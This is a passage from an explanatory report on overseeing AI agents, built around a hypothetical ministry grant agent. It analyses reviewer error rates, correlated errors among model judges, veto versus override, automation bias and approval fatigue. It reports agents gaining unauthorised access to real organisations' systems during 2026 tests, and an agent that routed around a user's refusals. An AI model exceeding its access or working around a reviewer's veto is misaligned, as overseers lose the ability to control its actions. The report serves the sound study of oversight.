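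Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against judging a supervisor by the number of halts. Frequent halts may reflect vigilance, or they may mean that earlier checks are failing. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative. A supervisor can also fail to use the most important of its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and intervened repeatedly, but it never took the final step, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have supervisors record their decisions not to act so that others can review them.

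A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company facing an expensive halt might withdraw or move the work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a statute will eventually be necessary. They support their design with fifty older institutions, from football referees to quarantine, but concede that these are illustrations and don't show the design would work for AI. Three of them disclose that they develop tools for reviewing decisions, and they would presumably gain if companies had to keep the records they recommend.

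A supervisor cannot halt an agent she doesn't know exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though a vendor of control software commissioned the survey and they treat the figure as rough. They want every agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. A register of these details would give the ministry's overseer a list of the agents she could stop and whom to call about each one.

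### How long it took to notice in 2026

The power to suspend an AI system is of little use until someone notices a reason to use it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

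Anthropic's delay was longer. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations, where it found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents went back to April, and Anthropic announced them on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An earlier search of these records might have found the first case months sooner.

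These few incidents at two companies cannot establish a typical delay. But both companies had unusually skilled staff and full access to their own records, so a ministry has little reason to expect shorter delays. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording the time between the first significant sign and an adequate assessment of it. At the ministry, each week between the first complaint about an old grant and a halt would add another 100 refusals.

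### Deciding to restart

A stock exchange can reopen after a 15-minute pause because the pause is meant to give people time to think. Faulty software should not restart on a timer. If Knight's eighth server had stopped for 15 minutes and then resumed, it would have continued buying and selling. The ministry's agent should stay halted until somebody has found the cause, and a person outside the digital unit should confirm that the corrected agent gets the earlier cases right.

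An overseer might halt the agent for a bad reason, or for a good reason that no longer applies. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a quick appeal for the company. If somebody overrode a stop, the record would show who and why. The ministry's overseer might be able to order a three-day pause on her own authority, long enough to read the 11 files and show them to somebody else. She could limit it to refusals that cite a current grant, so the other 9,600 decisions a week would continue and the pause would be easy to defend.

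The agent could then resume in stages. Its first 300 new decisions on whether a grant is current might take effect only after a person had checked them. If all 300 were right, the error rate for that kind of decision would very probably be below 1%, compared with 25% before the halt. The ministry should also make reopening the old refusals a condition of restarting, because the digital unit would have less reason to reopen them quickly once the agent was working again. If the fault had run for a year, 5,200 people would be waiting for a new decision.

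## When a reviewer improves decisions and when it spoils them

The ministry's agent makes 9,800 sound decisions and 200 wrong ones each week. If a reviewer examines all 10,000 before they take effect, catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly blocks 5% of the sound ones, she stops 160 wrong decisions and 490 sound ones. About three quarters of her vetoes are mistakes, even though she judges almost 95% of the decisions correctly, because sound decisions outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1.

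Her veto may still be worth having if a *wrongful pass* (a bad decision she lets through) does much more harm than a *wrongful block* (a sound decision she stops). With these error rates, a wrongful pass must do more than about three times as much harm (490 ÷ 160 ≈ 3.1).

Wrongly vetoing a grant refusal usually does less harm than failing to veto a wrong one. If the reviewer blocks a sound refusal, somebody has to look at the file again, but if she lets a wrong one through, the applicant loses the grant. The same may not be true of a veto over small awards, since little money is lost when a wrong one goes through.

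The same reviewer does much better where errors are common. Of the 400 refusals a week that cite a current grant, 100 are wrong. If her error rates were the same for these files, she would stop 80 wrong refusals and block 15 sound ones. If retraining halved the agent's overall error rate to 1%, she would stop 80 wrong decisions across all the files but block 495 sound ones. Her review would then do more good than harm only if a wrongful pass were more than six times as harmful as a wrongful block. As an agent improves, its reviewer must improve too or concentrate on the cases where the agent is weakest.

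### Adding a second reviewer

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining fallible judgements about projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if two bureaus both accept it. In a *polyarchy*, it goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it. The paper shows that a polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. If the bureaus or firms are treated as reviewers, either one can veto a decision in a hierarchy, while both must object to block it in a polyarchy.

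Suppose the ministry hires a second reviewer with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If either can block a decision, a wrong one passes only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). That lets through only 8 wrong decisions a week, but the reviewers also block about 956 sound ones. If both must object to block a decision, they block only about 25 sound decisions a week but let 72 wrong ones through.

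The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree. At the ministry they would disagree about 64 wrong decisions and 931 sound ones each week. Blocking all of these makes sense only if a wrongful pass does more than about 14.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block (931 ÷ 64). That may be true of a large payment that the ministry could never recover, but probably not of most grants. A single reviewer's results fall halfway between those of the two rules, so one of the rules will always do at least as well, though it takes twice as much reading.

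Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees and asked how many members a committee should have and how many must agree. If the ministry had three reviewers and any two could block a decision, about 21 wrong decisions would pass and about 71 sound ones would be blocked. Both numbers are far lower than with one reviewer, but the arrangement requires 30,000 readings a week and three people whose mistakes are unrelated.

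These figures also depend on reviewers being equally strict under every rule. When Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer choose the most profitable standard, those in a hierarchy accepted projects more readily because each knew that someone else would check or had already checked. This can change which rule is better. A larger share of good projects favours the polyarchy when standards are fixed, but in an example with adjustable standards and equal gains and losses, the hierarchy did better whenever more than half the projects were good. The ministry should therefore tell its reviewers which rule applies and measure their error rates under that rule.

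A rule that a payment goes through unless a reviewer objects has the same effect as a rule that it goes through only if every reviewer approves, provided they all answer. If one doesn't answer and none of the others object, the payment goes through under the first rule but not the second.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Two reviewers with the same training will often miss the same errors. If each misses a wrong decision with probability p, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1−p), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same decisions. With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the chance is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. If either reviewer can block a decision, 24 out of 200 wrong decisions a week would pass, compared with 8 if the misses were unrelated.

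The same formula gives the number of sound decisions that both reviewers would block. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of mistake:

| Who can block | Wrong decisions that pass, unrelated mistakes | Sound decisions blocked, unrelated mistakes | Wrong decisions that pass, correlation 0.5 | Sound decisions blocked, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 490 | 40 | 490 |
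| Either of two | 8 | 956 | 24 | 723 |
| Two who must agree | 72 | 25 | 56 | 257 |

The more often two reviewers make the same mistakes, the closer both rules come to the results of a single reviewer. Letting either reviewer block a decision becomes less effective at stopping wrong decisions, and requiring both to object becomes less effective at protecting sound ones. The ministry would pay for two reviewers and lose much of the benefit of either rule.

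A single correlation figure can also hide errors that every reviewer misses. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own chance of getting past a reviewer, which is close to 100% for some answers. Suppose all the ministry's reviewers use the digital unit's definition of "current". They miss all 100 refusals that rest on it, and each catches 80% of the other 100 errors. One reviewer lets 120 wrong decisions through, two let through 104, and three about 101. Adding more reviewers who use the same definition could never bring the number below 100.

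For the same reason, the paper argues that anyone testing a reviewer should use errors the system has made. A reviewer might easily catch errors invented for the test and still miss those the system tends to make.

### How often language models share mistakes

Using AI models as reviewers would make it affordable to check all 10,000 decisions, but different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

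Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate job applicants' CVs, and used the ratings to simulate a market of 20 firms. Each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the models' agreement was error. Still, someone refused by one model can't count on another to decide differently.

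Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such agreement weakens a panel. He gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions from each of three collections, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, and he treated the majority's answer as correct. He estimated the panel's number of independent votes as k ÷ (1 + (k−1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the main collection φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. If the misses of the ministry's two reviewers had the same correlation, about 20 wrong decisions a week would get past both.

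Unanimity was also a weak sign of accuracy. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them. Whether some of these answers were errors is debatable, because people disagreed about many of the questions. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes.

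Larger panels did little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kinds of question and found that 32 models were still worth only about two votes in judging whether an answer was right. They raised the accuracy of panels of five and seven by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. An operator that picks the models with the best test scores may therefore get a worse panel.

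Voting also wastes some of the differences that do exist between models. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 30 models and found that a majority vote beat the group's best member in only about 10% of groups, even though every group had a member who correctly answered questions that the best one got wrong. Debate is not an easy fix either. *SLMJury* (2026) found that small models acting as judges were less accurate after debating than the strongest participant working alone.

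A different model is a better reviewer than a copy of the agent. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker form of this bias between different models. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable, so the problem may grow.

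In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model together found 43% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's leading model raised the share to 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study is also small, and planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own.

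These experiments mostly used short questions with known answers, and none used grant files, so the ministry should not rely on their exact figures. It could measure the correlation between its own two reviewers' misses by giving both a few hundred of the agent's past errors and counting how many both miss.

### Replacing a decision instead of stopping it

A reviewer who can override decisions can do more damage than one who can only veto them, because her mistakes turn sound decisions into wrong ones. Suppose all the ministry's decisions are yes or no, and the reviewer reverses every decision she would otherwise have blocked. Each week she corrects 160 wrong decisions and spoils 490 sound ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 530.

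If the reviewer has only a veto, the same 650 cases go back for a fresh decision. If the official who decides them again gets 5% wrong, the ministry has about 33 wrong decisions among the returned cases and 40 that the reviewer missed, for a total of about 73. The veto reduces errors as long as the official gets fewer than about a quarter of the returned cases wrong, but 490 people whose original decisions were sound have to wait longer.

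According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), replacing answers improves accuracy only if c > γ × p₀/(1−p₀), where p₀ is the share of answers that were right beforehand, c is the share of wrong answers that the reviser corrects, and γ is the share of right answers that the reviser spoils. When 98% of decisions are sound, p₀/(1−p₀) is 49, so even a reviewer who corrected every wrong decision would lower accuracy if she spoiled more than about 2% of the sound ones.

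In one of Reitich's experiments, two small models each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after seeing the other's solutions. Llama 3.2 was right 84% of the time alone, but seeing the weaker Mistral's solutions made it less accurate, as it corrected 32 answers and spoiled 114. Mistral was right only 35% of the time alone and improved greatly after seeing Llama's solutions, correcting 263 answers and spoiling 10.

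Newer models still introduce errors as well as correct them when they review their own judgements. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a simulation's errors undermine a research conclusion, then asks them to review their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. Terra revised its choices nearly as often as Sol, but its overall score rose by only one point.

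Finding an error is also easier than fixing it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that checked their own work on computing tasks. When a check indicated an error, there was one about 93% of the time, but the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they correctly detected. An outside reviewer might do better, but the result suggests that someone may be competent to veto a decision but not to override it with another. This matters most when a decision has many possible answers. A reviewer may see at once that a 40,000-euro award is too high without knowing whether it should be 15,000 or 25,000.

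### An experiment on override that requires proof

A veto is slower than an override, and the delay is hard to defend when the right answer is obvious. One compromise is to let a reviewer replace a decision only if she can prove that it breaks a rule. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared this arrangement with unrestricted override.

In each of Ali's tasks, the agent had seven options. It first had to obey a binding rule, then choose the best option the rule allowed. In one set of 96 tasks, the options were portfolios of public projects. A portfolio had to stay within a budget and serve enough members of a protected group, and the best choice was the permitted portfolio with the greatest public benefit. In the other set, the agent had to choose a policy that suited seven people with different preferences, one of whom had special protection.

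A reviewing model received the task and a proposed choice, and returned a recommendation with supporting figures. *Broad override* replaced the proposal with any readable recommendation. The *evidence gate* replaced it only if a program confirmed that the proposal broke the rule and the recommendation did not. Ali applied both arrangements to the same reviews, so any difference in outcome came from how much power the reviewer had, not from the content of its reviews.

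He used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and gave each reviewer equal numbers of three kinds of proposal. The table shows how much more often the final choice was the best permitted one under the evidence gate than under broad override, in percentage points, for the portfolio tasks:

| Proposal | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Already the best permitted choice | +59.4 | +40.6 |
| Breaks the rule | −2.1 | 0.0 |
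| Permitted but not the best | −51.0 | −87.5 |

The gate never lets a reviewer change a correct proposal, so the top row is also the share of correct proposals that reviewers spoiled under broad override. The bottom row shows that the gate also prevented improvements. With broad override, Mistral changed 87.5% of the permitted but inferior proposals to the best choice, and the gate blocked all of those changes. Requiring proof did little harm when the proposal broke the rule, because the reviewers could nearly always prove the violation.

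Which arrangement is better overall depends on how common each kind of proposal is. Ali writes the overall effect as Δ = Σπδ, the sum of each kind's share of proposals (π) multiplied by its effect in the table (δ). With equal shares, the effect for Qwen is (59.4 − 2.1 − 51.0) ÷ 3 = +2.1 points, and for Mistral it is (40.6 + 0 − 87.5) ÷ 3 = −15.6 points. The gate therefore seems to help slightly with Qwen as the reviewer and to do considerable harm with Mistral, although Qwen's result is small enough to be due to chance.

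But Ali chose to give the three kinds of proposal equal shares. If 80% of proposals were correct, 10% broke the rule and 10% were permitted but inferior, and the reviewer's effect on each kind stayed the same, the gate would beat unrestricted override by 42.2 points with Qwen as the reviewer and by 23.7 with Mistral. Among proposals that obey the rule, the gate does better once more than 46% are correct with Qwen, or more than 68% with Mistral. The ministry's agent is far above both thresholds. The ministry would not see a benefit of the same size, since no ministry would keep a reviewer who spoiled 40% of sound decisions. But even a good reviewer with unrestricted override would have many sound decisions to spoil and few wrong ones to correct.

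Across the three kinds of portfolio proposal, the gate also raised the share of final choices that obeyed the rule by 28.5 percentage points with Qwen and 4.2 with Mistral. This was partly because unrestricted reviewers sometimes replaced a permitted choice with a forbidden one.

The reviewers may have made so many changes because the form always asked them for a recommendation. Ali tested this on 48 of the policy tasks by letting the reviewers keep the proposal, replace it or refer it to someone else. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model referred any cases. The option to keep a proposal therefore protected correct proposals with only one of the models, whereas the gate protected them whichever model was reviewing.

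The experiment is a useful demonstration by a single author, but it has considerable limits. Both models are small, the tasks are artificial, and a program could always work out the right answer. The rules themselves determine the direction of two of the three effects, so for those two the experiment measures only their size with these reviewers. When the models wrote their own proposals for the policy tasks, they found the best choice in only 8 and 4 cases out of 96, far below the accuracy of an agent that is right 98% of the time. Ali tested neither human reviewers nor the leading commercial models.

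### Which power the ministry's reviewer should have

An evidence gate has the same weakness as the governance hub, because it enforces whatever rule somebody has written into it. If the checking program used the digital unit's definition of "current", it would reject the proof from the reviewer, the only person who had noticed the 100 wrongful refusals, and all of them would stand.

With the correct definition, the ministry could let its reviewer override any refusal that the register proves wrong. The applicant would not have to wait for another official, and a mistaken objection would fail the check against the register. If the reviewer suspects an error but cannot prove it, she could veto the decision and send the case back. Ali suggests a similar division, in which the reviewer corrects provable violations directly and everything else goes to a further vote or a person, but he did not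 test it.

When an award depends on which projects will help the region most, the reviewer should be able to veto it only on a stated ground, such as a failure to consider part of the application.

This division would still leave a lot of work. If she caught 80 of the 100 refusals that misread "current", she could correct those at once. Her other 570 objections each week would go back for a fresh decision, so somebody else would have to read 114 files every working day.

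## Whether human reviewers can keep up

At ten minutes each, the agent's 10,000 weekly decisions would take about 1,667 hours to read. That would require 42 reviewers reading 40 hours a week, or 56 if meetings and breaks left each of them 30 hours. A ministry that bought an agent to save on caseworkers is unlikely to hire that many people to check it. A single reviewer with a veto over every decision would have about 14 seconds for each one in a 40-hour week.

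She could stop any decision, and the ministry could truthfully say so, but she would have little idea which ones to stop. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater", because an official may be formally responsible while relying on the machine in practice. The earlier calculations assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of wrong decisions, but recent experiments suggest that this figure is too high.

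### Automation bias and Green's objection

*Automation bias* is relying too readily on a machine. A reviewer may either overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm or follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. The ministry's reviewer might read in the file that a grant ended in March and still accept the agent's claim that it is current. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. The bias persists with newer systems, including those used in medical diagnosis, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

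*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and concludes that most research contradicts their central assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. When people override algorithms, they usually make the decision worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Explaining an algorithm's output did not reliably improve oversight, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

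Green's second argument is that oversight rules can make things worse by permitting agencies to use flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged concerns about errors and bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but let judges consult it in sentencing if they used their own discretion. Green adds that such rules shift blame from the officials who chose the system to front-line staff with little power over it. With 14 seconds a file, the ministry's reviewer would have signed off all 100 refusals based on a misreading of "current", and the digital unit could have used her signature to blame her.

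He proposed requiring an agency to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it as planned, and then to win public approval before using it. This resembles O'Keefe's consent before deployment, but it usefully adds that the agency must produce evidence about its reviewers as well as its software.

Green was writing about algorithms that advise a human decision-maker, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Later research on such advice is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that they often override algorithms and that one recent study found a subset of judges who outperformed the algorithm. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, found that the algorithm reduced caseworkers' tendency to investigate Black children, while the caseworkers prevented some of the extra scrutiny that the algorithm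 would have brought on Hispanic families, among others. Judges and caseworkers take cases one at a time and often have information the algorithm lacks, but somebody who approves an AI agent's actions in bulk has neither advantage.

### How often people notice planted errors

Reviewers miss many errors even without automation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, scientists reviewing manuscripts found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted, and training helped little. So automation bias cannot fully explain weak review.

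The largest recent test of people supervising an AI agent comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

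Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing people's approvals with the automated check. The testers may have been careless because their own code wasn't at risk, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked. A ministry's reviewer should do better than a programmer whose work each request interrupts. If she did no better, she would stop 27 of the 200 wrong decisions each week.

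*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which participants did much better. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven and blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

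The conditions were easier than the ministry's. The session took about 11 minutes, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of them were out of bounds, whereas the ministry's agent errs in one decision out of 50. Some participants may also have been glad to have the insurance.

A second group in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that an automated check had referred to them. The check had caught all seven excesses, but participants still approved 46% of them. An accurate check is therefore much less effective if a person can override it with a click.

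### What a high approval rate means

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers call it *approval fatigue* when frequent requests lead people to "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

That figure proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer at the ministry would approve 98% of decisions. Under some of the guidance that Green surveyed, a decision would count as fully automated if the human agreed with the algorithm too often. If such guidance required a ministry reviewer to disagree with 10% of decisions, the reviewer would have to object to at least 800 sound ones a week.

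Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers many of those rules broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often approval prevents harm.

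Experienced users may supervise Claude Code differently from new users. They let it run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions and interrupt it in 9% of work steps, compared with about 20% and 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Either explanation could apply to these users. Stepping in works best for a programmer who can watch the work and undo it, and the ministry's reviewer can seldom do either.

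### What happened when output tripled

The best evidence on workload comes from one software company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it joins the main code. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

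| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Merged into the main code | 91% | 85% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, but the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Nearly all of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Because volume had tripled, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on fell. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

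AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more comments, so reviewers were not just approving them without scrutiny. The share that merged was slightly lower, but authors may themselves have abandoned some of the unmerged changes.

The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. That might mean that automated review made up for the missing human review, or that much of the human review had never caught anything. He and colleagues treat this result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because many defects never lead to a reversal. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new programs, and developers chose when to start using AI. A ministry would get even less warning of declining quality, because wrongful refusals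 look the same as correct ones, whereas faulty software tends to break in front of its users.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Fewer, larger approval points** are promising if each one gives the reviewer something worth judging. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. People can reject a plan that isn't dangerous, so this shows that they engage more with plans, but not that they are better at detecting danger in them.

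Reducing the number of requests is not enough. Yan's third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group approved 67% of the excesses that reached them. Their rules and answers together blocked about 40% of excesses, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action. The groups were small and Yan recruited some of the third group later, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but nothing in the results suggests that fewer requests made people more careful.

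The ministry could have its reviewer approve decisions in groups. For example, she would see that 400 refusals this week cite a current grant, read 11 of them in under two hours, and then release or hold all 400. Reading every one would take 67 hours.

If a payment lapses when no reviewer answers within a time limit, inattention cannot let it through. None of these studies tested such a limit, but they give reason to expect that people would get round it. Many users switch off the questions that Claude Code waits for them to answer. The company that He and colleagues studied began to approve some changes automatically as its review queue grew. At the ministry, thousands of lapsed awards would bring complaints within days, and a reviewer could prevent them most quickly by approving files she had not read. The limit therefore suits a small number of large payments, where she has time to answer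 properly.

Test cases with known errors show whether review is happening, though they do not directly improve it. Suppose the reviewer reads 200 files a week and the ministry adds ten files with errors each week. If she finds 40 of the 50 added over five weeks, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The ministry should draw the test cases from the agent's past mistakes, and someone outside the digital unit should choose them. Otherwise, none will involve the misreading of "current".

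The result will probably still overstate somewhat how well she catches errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and ten planted files would raise the share of errors in her pile from 2% to nearly 7%.

The same paper reports an experiment, apparently with language models as the reviewers. When the reviewer believed that 3% of drafts were faulty and the true figure was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews skipped every check. None did when the reviewer knew the true figure. People may react differently, but once the ministry knows that a quarter of refusals citing a current grant are wrong, it has an obvious reason to tell its reviewer. If she has heard only the agent's average error rate of 2%, she will check those refusals too lightly.

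**Rotation** has weaker support. In Anthropic's study, the detection rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, which suggests that people should review in short spells. But if every tester had been as alert as those early in a session, the overall rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Rotating staff between jobs might also stop a reviewer from growing too close to the digital unit, though each newcomer would have to learn the ministry's rules before she could recognise a breach.

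AI assistance for the reviewer has produced the largest measured gain. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that carries out scientific research and keeps a full record of its steps, along with "audit agents" that scientists can use to question the record. Among participants with an audit agent, the share of reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high as among those with only the paper and code. The system's developers ran this test, and the ratio does not show how many errors either group missed.

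The reviewer may defer to her assistant as she might have deferred to the agent. Spatola reports from experiments that systems giving direct answers led people to rely on them more over time and then miss even obvious errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes two studies, concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people judging an AI system that is usually right. An assistant that presents evidence is probably safer than one that recommends a verdict. When a refusal cites a current grant, the assistant could show the grant's end date beside the application date. If that cut the check from ten minutes to one, a person could read all 400 such refusals in a working day. The dates should come straight from the grants register.

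The ministry could also hide the agent's decision until the reviewer has reached her own, so that she can't defer to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this among the possible safeguards, along with requiring written reasons for agreeing with the agent and auditing a sample of the cases where reviewers agree. Hiding the decision means each file takes the full ten minutes to review, so the ministry could do this only for a sample of files or for the largest awards.

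### Whether an unused veto deters

Defenders of a rarely used veto can reply that it still affects what people propose, just as legislators write bills differently when they expect a president's veto. The digital unit might also test a new version of the agent more carefully because a reviewer could block it.

The deterrent effect depends on how likely the unit thinks a veto is. Suppose skipping a test saves the unit 100,000 euros and a veto would cost it 500,000 euros in delay. The unit can then expect to gain by skipping the test if it puts the chance of a veto below 20%. A reviewer who noticed faults as often as Yan's participants did would deter the unit, but one who noticed them as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would not.

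Even an inattentive reviewer can deter faults that repeat. If she reads 200 random files a week, about two will be refusals in which the agent misread "current". If she has a 13.6% chance of noticing each one, she has a 24% chance of catching at least one in a week and a 93% chance over ten weeks. By then the agent will have wrongly refused 1,000 people. These figures also assume that she does not share the unit's definition of "current". She has only one chance to catch a fault in a single large payment, so her veto deters much less there.

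A veto can change what an agent does next, mainly because someone has programmed a response to it. When Anthropic's automated check blocks a command, Claude Code usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a refusal by looking for another route. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another approach, and could no longer tell whether it respected the intended boundary. If a reviewer blocks an award because the applicant seems fraudulent, an agent that treats the veto as an obstacle might pay the same person under another scheme.

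A developer could try to create something like deterrence by training the agent to avoid decisions that reviewers veto. None of these experiments tested that, and the veto counts suggest it would work poorly. Training on the vetoes of the reviewer who stopped 160 wrong decisions and 490 sound ones would mostly penalize sound decisions. It would also teach the agent that the errors she missed get through. The ministry would have to confirm that each veto was correct before using it in training.

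Deterrence therefore has to work on the digital unit, which can change the agent's instructions and has reasons to fear delay and embarrassment. The unit also has to believe that the reviewer is paying attention. A year without a veto could mean that the unit has been careful or that the reviewer has stopped reading, and the easiest way to tell is to plant errors in the material she reviews and see whether she catches them.

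## How disagreement among overseers frees the agent

Even a reviewer who reads every file carefully may be unable to correct the agent if she needs the consent of other overseers who like what it has done. Suppose the minister has told the agent to spend half of its 5 million euros a week in city districts. After an update, the agent gives more weight to well-completed forms, and the city's share rises to 80%, which moves 1.5 million euros a week away from rural applicants. Whether the overseers reverse this shift depends on how many of them must agree and what each wants.

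### Veto players and the status quo

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines *veto players* as people or groups whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In the United States, the House of Representatives, the Senate and the President are veto players for ordinary laws. Each party in a coalition government is also a veto player.

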